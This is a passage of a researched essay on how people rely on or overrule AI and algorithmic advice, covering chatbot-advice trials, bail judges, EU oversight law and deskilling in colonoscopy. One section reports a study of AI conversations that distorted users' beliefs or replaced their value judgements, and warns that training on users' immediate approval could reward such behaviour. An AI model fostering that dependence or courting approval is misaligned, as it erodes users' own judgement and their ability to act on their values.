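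The advice did not make people feel better two or three weeks later. Immediately after the conversation, those who had discussed a problem reported lower well-being than those who had chatted about hobbies, but by the follow-up the two groups reported the same well-being. People who said they had followed the advice had improved more than those who had not, but this was equally true of advice about hobbies. Those who followed the advice may have been more ready to make changes anyway. The follow-up was also too soon to show whether a change of career was wise.

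The trial by Luettgau and colleagues is strong evidence that people are willing to act on a chatbot's advice, but weak evidence that doing so makes their decisions worse. It therefore leaves open whether participants relied on the chatbot too much. The researchers did not record what participants would have done without it, so someone who saw a doctor as already planned counts as having followed advice to see one. Participants may also have misremembered what they did or said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. A review found potential harm in only 0.09% of the chatbot's messages, and a filter replaced those before anyone saw them.

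### Handing over judgement in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* looked for signs of harm in about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. It classed conversations as potentially disempowering if they could leave users with false beliefs, replace users' own value judgements, or lead users to act against their values. Claude Opus 4.5 rated the conversations so no researcher had to read them. In a validation sample, over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale.

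Anthropic estimates that severe cases were rare, occurring in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for distorted beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. A conversation counted as severe for value judgements only if the user systematically handed moral questions to the AI, for example by saying that they trusted only its ethical guidance. Mild cases were much more common, occurring in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations.

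These averages cover every kind of conversation, including the 40% or so that involved software development, where the risk was very low. In conversations about relationships and lifestyle, roughly 8% had at least moderate potential for one of the three harms. Some users asked Claude what to say to a romantic partner dozens of times in one conversation and apparently sent its messages word for word, though nobody had pushed them to do so.

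The researchers also looked for evidence that harm had occurred, and found signs that a user had acted against their own values in 0.018% of conversations, or about 270 in the whole sample. Some users said that a message they had sent "wasn't me", or that they should have trusted their intuition. The count is probably an underestimate, because people who regret taking advice may never tell the chatbot.

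Users rated potentially disempowering conversations more favourably than others. Ratings fell below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values, but not when users seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it. A company that trains its models on users' immediate approval could therefore reward behaviour that some users later regret. Moderate or worse cases became more common among rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, though the kinds of people who leave ratings may also have changed.

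The gap between 75% in the British trial and less than 1 in 1,000 here is smaller than it looks. Luettgau and colleagues counted any advice that people said they had followed, whereas the severe category in *Who's in Charge?* covers only extreme dependence or distortion. Someone who once asked Claude whether to accept a job and did as it suggested might count as following advice in a trial like the British one, but would be unlikely to count as a severe case here.

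### Why people sometimes reject good advice

Other research has found that people can also rely too little on automated recommendations. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to bet on either a statistical model or a human forecaster. In one task, the model used business students' applications to predict how well they would do. People who had seen the model make predictions, including some mistakes, were less likely to bet on it, even when they had also seen it do better than the human. They seemed more willing to forgive mistakes made by a person.

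Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found the reverse in *Algorithm Appreciation*. Their participants made an estimate, received advice and could then revise it. A standard measure of how far someone moves towards the advice is

$$\text{weight on advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

People typically gave more weight to the same advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. The weight is how far someone moves from their first guess towards the advice, as a fraction of the gap between the two. It runs from 0, if they ignore the advice, to 1, if they adopt it completely. Someone who guesses 40, is advised 60 and settles on 55 has given the advice a weight of 15/20, or 0.75.

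These findings are compatible, because the participants in *Algorithm Appreciation* had not watched the algorithm fail. Their preference for algorithms was weaker when the alternative was their own judgement instead of a stranger's. Professional forecasters gave algorithmic advice less weight than laypeople did, which made them less accurate. Experience with a system can increase or reduce reliance on it. In the mammography experiment, the radiologists saw ten correct suggestions before the first wrong one, which may have increased their reliance.

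People also consider the reasons they are given, at least on some questions. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted an AI's moral advice when it came with a bad justification. Bad advice is harder to reject on a puzzle with a tempting wrong answer, because a bad explanation for that answer can look good.

People also defer to bad advice from other people. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice harmed doctors' diagnoses to a similar extent whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. In the Newcomb-style experiments described earlier, people gave up a benefit more often in response to a human expert's prediction than to an AI's.

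Under-reliance could lead to worse decisions if AI systems become better than the people who consult them. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 doctors worked through complex imaginary cases. The median score was 76% for doctors who could use GPT-4 and 74% for those who could not, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors may have rejected good suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, or asked the model poor questions. The trial did not test these explanations, so it is unclear how much of the gap was due to aversion to AI advice.

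### Which remedies work?

A good remedy has to help people tell right advice from wrong, because making them more suspicious of all advice can make their decisions worse. Suppose a warning led the radiologist in the earlier example to give up 3 right answers instead of 6, but also to keep 12 wrong answers instead of 6. Her over-reliance would halve, but her score would fall from 78 to 75.

Warnings may not reduce over-reliance. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* notes that clinicians followed wrong advice about chest X-rays even after being told that the system was unreliable. Training does not always prevent over-reliance either. Sánchez reports a trial of 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received some deliberately wrong suggestions from a language model still reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered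 ones. The trial included no untrained doctors, so it could not show whether they would have done worse.

Explanations often make advice more persuasive without making it easier to check. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. But in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the problem alone. People can easily check a route drawn on a map for dead ends, but they can't easily check an explanation of why someone would be happy in Canada.

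Stating confidence works somewhat better. Kim and colleagues (2024) found in "I'm Not Sure, But..." that people agreed with a language model less often, and answered more accurately, when it expressed uncertainty in the first person. This reduced over-reliance but did not eliminate it. The method depends on the model being less confident when it is wrong. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found that confidence scores helped people decide when to trust a system but did not make their joint decisions more accurate. Dratsch also suggests showing the probability of each output, according to the radiologists' society RSNA, but the mammography experiment did not test this.

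*Answering first* and *enforced pauses* are both meant to make people think before they accept advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested them in *To Trust or to Think*, along with a design that showed advice only on request. Taken together, the three designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations alone did, and they helped most among people who already enjoyed thinking hard. However, participants liked them less, so a company competing for users would have little reason to adopt them. Answering first could also make people stick to a wrong answer, which is one of the suggested explanations for the doctors' results with GPT-4.

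People need a reason to check automated advice as well as the time to do it. In their second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some participants 30 seconds per puzzle and the rest as long as they liked. When people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed its answer 72% of the time with the limit and 75% without it. Removing the limit improved accuracy generally, but there was no sign that people used the extra time to catch the chatbot's mistakes.

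*Rewards and feedback* had a larger effect. In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the control group. They also followed its right answers slightly more often, so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more distrustful. Shaw and Nave always combined the reward with the feedback, so it is unclear which mattered more.

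Rewards and feedback made people more accurate, but there is no sign that they reduced the harm from wrong advice. When people solved puzzles alone, accuracy was 42% in the control group and 64% with rewards and feedback. When the chatbot was set to be wrong, accuracy was 31% and 46%. Wrong advice therefore left people about 12 percentage points below what they achieved alone in the control group, and about 19 points below with rewards and feedback, though the difference between those gaps could be due to chance.

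Making people accountable may help if they feel accountable. In the 1998 study of pilots, telling pilots that they would have to account for their performance made no clear difference. Pilots who felt accountable, whether or not they had been told this, were more likely to check the automation and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

All of these remedies assume that people can still do the checking. Sánchez describes a study of 19 endoscopists in Poland, who look for growths that can become bowel cancer. They found at least one such growth in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI in the three months afterwards. Other changes at the clinics could explain the fall, and nobody knows whether it lasted.

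The most effective remedy in Shaw and Nave's experiments is unavailable for the largest decisions in life, because nobody can tell a couple within seconds whether they were right to marry. A couple deciding whether to marry could still write down what they think before asking a chatbot, then ask it for the strongest reason to conclude otherwise. That would at least give them their own answer to compare with its advice, but none of these experiments tested this approach on such decisions.

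### Human oversight in law

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include screening job applicants, assessing people's credit and deciding university admissions. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and remain aware of automation bias, which the article describes as a possible tendency to rely too much on that output. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

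Awareness is probably the least effective part of this. Clinicians who were told that a system was unreliable still followed its wrong advice, and so did doctors who had taken a course on AI. A developer could better serve the article's purpose by asking overseers for their own assessment before showing them the system's recommendation, or by regularly testing them with known errors and telling them which ones they missed.

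Under the Act's original timetable, these duties were to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit, so an organisation needs to check which date applies to it.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the person explicitly consents, the decision is necessary for a contract, or a specific law authorises it. In the first two cases, the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

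The word "solely" in Article 22 creates a loophole, because a company could employ someone to approve whatever the system recommends. European data protection authorities have said that human involvement must be meaningful and come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to lend. Article 22 can therefore apply even when a person makes the final decision.

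These laws mainly protect people from decisions that organisations make about them. A university that uses AI to rank applicants may have duties under both. A student who asks a general-purpose chatbot which degree to choose makes the decision herself, so Article 22 does not cover it, and the chatbot would not normally count as a high-risk system. The same is true of most of the personal advice in the British trial. Three-quarters of the people who received that advice said they had followed it.

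## When should a person overrule an accurate prediction?

People argued about overruling formulas long before AI. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared forecasts of how patients, prisoners or students would turn out. Some forecasts came from an expert who studied the case, and others from a clerk who put a few facts into a formula. Meehl found about 20 studies that had tried both. In every one the formula did at least as well as the expert, even though many of the formulas could have been much better.

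William Grove and colleagues (2000) later reviewed 136 studies that compared experts' predictions with those of a formula. Meehl wrote in a preface, quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, that no more than about one in twenty favoured the expert. In a 1996 summary, Grove and Meehl counted 64 wins for the formula, 64 near-ties and 8 wins for the expert. If the formula costs less, a tie is also a reason to use it.

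Some psychologists objected to such comparisons because every person is unique. Gordon Allport argued that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, a particular delinquent from a broken home does not necessarily have an 80% chance of reoffending. The delinquent may well differ from the others, but that alone does not show whether his risk is above or below 80%. Improving on the group's figure requires knowing something about him that it does not take into account.

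### The broken leg

Meehl gave an example of such knowledge. If a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema, but a psychologist knows he has just broken his leg, the psychologist can confidently overrule the formula. The biographical article *Paul Meehl* explains that a broken leg is easy to establish and almost always keeps people at home. Meehl thought mental health professionals rarely had facts this clear, and so could rarely justify setting aside a valid formula.

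How strong such a fact must be depends on how confident the forecast is. Let $p$ be the forecast probability that something will happen. Let $L$ be how many times more common the new fact is when the event does not happen than when it does. The fact makes the event less likely than not only if

$$L > \frac{p}{1-p}$$

Suppose the man goes to the cinema on 90 of 100 Fridays. He looks tired on 18 of those 90 evenings, and on 4 of the 10 when he stays in. Looking tired is twice as common when he stays in (40% against 20%), so it gives the psychologist some evidence that he will stay in. But $L$ is only 2 here, and it would have to be above 9 to overturn a forecast of 0.9. He still goes out on 18 of the 22 Fridays when he looks tired, or 82%.

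The fact must also be missing from the formula. If the formula already accounts for tiredness, a psychologist who lowers the forecast because the man looks tired counts the same evidence twice.

A couple with an 80% forecast of divorce might feel that their relationship is exceptional. For that feeling to bring the risk below 50%, it would have to be more than four times as common among couples who stay together as among couples who divorce. Most couples probably feel it when they marry, so it is weak evidence. An applicant who has learned in confidence that the difficult manager at job A is about to leave has evidence much closer to the broken leg example.

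### How overrides change the score

Suppose a system answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 800 right. A person reverses 100 of its answers. If the system was right in $r$ of those cases, she loses $r$ right answers and gains $100 - r$, so the new total is

$$800 - r + (100 - r) = 900 - 2r$$

The total falls to 770 if the system was right in 65 of the cases she reversed, rises to 820 if it was right in only 40, and stays at 800 if it was right in 50.

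The person who ended up with 770 correct answers was better than chance at spotting errors. Of the 100 answers she reversed, 35 were wrong. If she had picked them at random, only about 20 would have been wrong, and the total would have fallen to 740. She still made the results worse because the other 65 answers had been right. To improve the results, more than half of the answers she reverses have to be wrong.

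Improving on a system's accuracy by overruling it gets harder as the system improves. When there are only two options, a person who reverses some of the system's answers improves accuracy only if more than half of those answers were wrong. If the system is right 80% of the time, errors must be more than 2.5 times as common among the answers she reverses as among all its answers. At 95% accuracy they must be more than 10 times as common, and at 99%, more than 50 times. With more than two options, an even larger share of the answers she reverses may need to be wrong, because she can replace one wrong answer with another.

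Counting right answers treats every mistake as equally bad, but some mistakes are worse than others. Suppose software labels 100 scans "no tumour", and each patient has an 8% chance of having one. A doctor who thinks a missed cancer is 20 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy should overrule all 100 labels. If an unnecessary biopsy counts as one unit of harm, overruling the labels causes 92 units, while following them causes 160 because 8 cancers are missed. She accepts the software's prediction that each patient probably has no tumour, and rejects only its recommendation against a biopsy. The applicant who took job A despite a 0.45 chance of a good fit also accepted the prediction and rejected the recommendation, because she had decided that a bad fit would not be so bad.

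A person can overrule a recommendation because she would weigh the outcomes differently from the way the system's cut-off does, even if she has no special forecasting ability. But if she finds herself doing this every time, she would do better to change the cut-off instead.

### Judges and bail

Courts provide some of the best evidence on real overrides. American bail judges decide whether a defendant goes free or stays in jail before trial, and many receive a computer's estimate of the risk. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) found that an algorithm could do substantially better than judges working alone. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied whether judges who see an algorithm's recommendation improve on it, using data on 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020.

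The algorithm used facts such as age and criminal record to score each defendant's risk of missing a court date or being arrested again. It recommended detention for about 16% of defendants. Judges overruled it in 54% of those cases and in 12% of the cases where it recommended release.

Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Otherwise, a judge who was more lenient than the algorithm's designers could look worse at predicting who would get into trouble only because she released more people. For a judge who released 80 of every 100 defendants, the researchers estimated what would have happened if the court had released the 80 with the lowest risk scores.

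On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than if they had chosen at random when to override it.

Good and bad judges overruled the algorithm about equally often and for similar-looking defendants, so the number of overrides does not show whether a judge overrules it well. They also had similar years of experience, though the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The main difference seems to have been how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic facts such as race. After hearing a case in which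 a released defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime, the weaker judges became much more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants.

The city could know that about six of its judges added something by overruling the algorithm, but the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify those six reliably. It therefore had no reliable way to let only the best judges overrule the algorithm.

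These judges also had few chances to discover a decisive fact that the prediction had missed. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, and the hearing usually lasted less than five minutes. Someone making a decision about her own life knows far more that a system might have missed. She also has stronger reasons to believe that she is an exception, so we can't tell from the bail results whether she would do better.

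Other research on professionals is mixed. In a study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), cited by Angelova and colleagues, hiring managers who often overruled a test's recommendations ended up with worse employees. Finkelstein and colleagues (2022) found that doctors and their close relatives were less likely than other people to follow medication guidelines, perhaps because they knew when the guidelines did not apply. There is also some evidence that child-welfare caseworkers improve the accuracy of decisions when they depart from an algorithm's risk scores.

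People may also follow or overrule a recommendation for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. Albright suggests that recommendations change the consequences judges face for their decisions. For example, if a released defendant commits a crime, the judge may face more blame if the recommendation was against release.

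Elections seem to have a similar effect. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024), judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then went back to normal. Missed court dates and new arrests hardly changed, so public scrutiny made the judges follow the recommendations more often without noticeably improving their decisions about when to follow them.

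### Learning from one side of the decision

Nobody can directly count how many of the judges' overrides were mistakes, because when a judge detains a defendant whom the algorithm would have released, nobody learns whether he would have returned for trial. The court does find out when she releases someone whom the algorithm would have detained.

This gap can make the data almost useless for comparing judges with the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues calculated that, without any assumptions about the detained defendants, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from zero to 98%. It could be zero if all of those defendants would have missed court or been arrested again, and 98% if none would have.

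The researchers got round this because the court assigned judges to shifts almost at random, so each judge saw similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone with a low risk score, and what those defendants did gives a good idea of what similar defendants detained by stricter judges would have done if released. Where no judge released everybody, the researchers estimated the result by extending the trend across judges.

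People who overrule advice about their own lives have no such comparison. A woman who rejects a system's advice ten times and is happy with her choices could become confident that she knows when to overrule it, even though the recommended options might have gone better.

A person could learn more about her own judgement from predictions whose outcomes don't depend on what she decides. If a system forecasts how long her building work will take, or whether a friend will finish a degree, she can write down her own forecast when she disagrees and later see which was closer. If the system's forecasts are usually closer, she has reason to doubt her judgement on questions without clear answers too, though doing better than the system would not prove that she can forecast her own marriage.

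### Do people and AI do better together?

A person and an AI system do not necessarily do better together than either would alone, even though each can catch the other's mistakes. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together.

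On average, people working with automated systems did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. If only accuracy mattered, it would usually have been better to find out whether the people or the system did better and leave the task to them or to it.

People and AI together outperformed either alone by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better than the AI, but did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Two tasks from a single set of experiments show this pattern, with an AI that was 73% accurate on both.

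| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems examined by Vaccaro and colleagues. They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when the AI is wrong. People who could barely distinguish real reviews from fake ones presumably had little idea which of the AI's answers to reject. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments did not test it directly.

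Showing people the AI's confidence or its reasons made no significant difference on average. Dividing the work might help more, for example by giving the AI only the part of a decision that it does better than people. Only three of the experiments assigned separate parts to people and AI in advance, and their average result was positive but far too uncertain to show whether this works.

These experiments all predate current AI models, but the later trial in which GPT-4 alone did better than doctors using it fits the same pattern. As models improve, AI will outperform people on more tasks. Unless people also get better at recognising its errors, letting them make the final decision will reduce accuracy more often than it used to.

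However, all of these experiments needed an agreed measure of success, such as whether a review was fake. They provide little evidence about a choice between two careers when the person deciding must also define a good result. The experiments also left out tasks that people or AI could not do alone. Combinations of people and AI had better average results on tasks that involved creating something, such as text or images, and did slightly better there than either alone, though the gain could have been due to chance.

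### Does the skill survive?

If people overrule AI well only when they are good at the task themselves, losing that skill would make their overrides worse. Suppose the person who raised the total from 800 to 820 gets out of practice, and the system is now right in 55 of the 100 cases she reverses. The total drops to 790, and she should stop overruling the system.

The best-known evidence of such a loss is the Polish study of bowel examinations mentioned earlier, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). It covered four centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to highlight possible growths on the screen. The AI was on for some days and off for others. The study compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before it arrived with 648 done without it in the three months afterwards. The 19 doctors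 had an average of almost 28 years' experience.

The share of examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Budzyń and colleagues still found a clear decline after adjusting for patients' age and sex. They think doctors who get used to AI may become less motivated and focused without it. But the number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change, so there is no sign that doctors missed more of the most dangerous growths.

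Critics have other explanations for the fall in detection. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, points out that the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 after the centres introduced AI, and that busier or more tired doctors may find less. The number rose mainly because Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. Detection also fell most at the centres where it had been highest, which could happen by chance if those centres had just had an unusually good three months. Sánchez adds that the study compared short periods in one country, so seasonal changes could have contributed.

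Another reason for caution is that doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without it before it was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials overstated AI's benefits because the doctors working without AI in those trials had already become worse from using it. But a change in patients or workload could also have lowered detection both with and without AI.

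*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no lasting loss of skill among thirteen doctors in Norway. The doctors carried out 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
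| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The Norwegian figures count examinations that found a growth of at least 5 millimetres, so they are not directly comparable with the Polish ones. Neither Norwegian group did significantly better or worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. AI helped the less experienced doctors while they were using it, but there is no sign that they learned much from it. Most of the apparent gain that remained at the end disappeared once the researchers allowed for differences between the doctors who did the examinations.

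Both studies may be right. When the researchers measured the doctors' unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once doctors stop using AI. But their study was small, and three of the less experienced doctors carried out 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase.

A longer study, described in *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), also found no decline. It followed 53 doctors over three years and 4,712 examinations. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas continued to improve when working without AI, and the others stayed about the same. But three years of extra experience could have hidden some harm from the AI.

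One of the three studies found a loss of skill, and it had the shortest follow-up. Mori told Scientific American that more studies are needed to confirm the effect, and that there is no established way to prevent it. All three studies measured how well doctors find growths by themselves, not how well they can tell when the AI is wrong, which is the skill they would need to overrule it.

### Practice and obsolete skills

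A much older argument holds that people develop judgement by using it. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that people become just by acting justly, as they become builders by building. He also observes that young people can excel at mathematics but not at practical wisdom, the ability to see what to do in a particular situation, because that takes experience. If he is right, someone who lets a machine make her ordinary decisions for 20 years will be poorly prepared when she has to overrule it.

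A common reply is that people need not keep skills they no longer use. Few drivers can start an engine with a hand crank, and hardly anyone regrets it. If a machine does something better and more cheaply, staying good at it takes time people could spend on something else. The evidence on satellite navigation also suggests that people who rely on a tool may lose less knowledge than critics fear.

A skill lost to automation is obsolete if nobody depends on it any more. Drivers don't need to know how to use a hand crank to notice that a modern car won't start. But a doctor who can no longer recognise a growth cannot tell when the software has missed one, so the skill isn't obsolete if the doctor's remaining job is to catch the software's mistakes. An organisation could consistently keep both the skill and the checking, or give up both, but it makes little sense to let staff lose the skill and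 still ask them to check the software.

Aristotle's argument has a weakness too, because practice does not always produce good judgement. Aristotle himself notes that playing the lyre produces bad players as well as good ones. The bail judges who did worse than the algorithm had as much experience as those who did better. The judges seem to have lacked a way to find out when they were wrong. The Polish doctors still worked without AI in almost half of their examinations, so if they did lose some skill, lack of practice is probably not the whole reason.

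The same is true of large personal decisions, which give people little practice and poor feedback. Making small decisions, such as choosing a dentist, might help people make large ones, such as choosing a career, but nobody has shown that it does. The case for practice is stronger for the part of a decision that a forecast doesn't settle, which is what the person wants. Someone who has lost the habit of predicting how a job will turn out can still look up a forecast. But if she has also lost the habit of asking what she wants from a job, she can't tell whether the system's recommendation reflects her values or somebody else's, so she can't know when she should overrule it.
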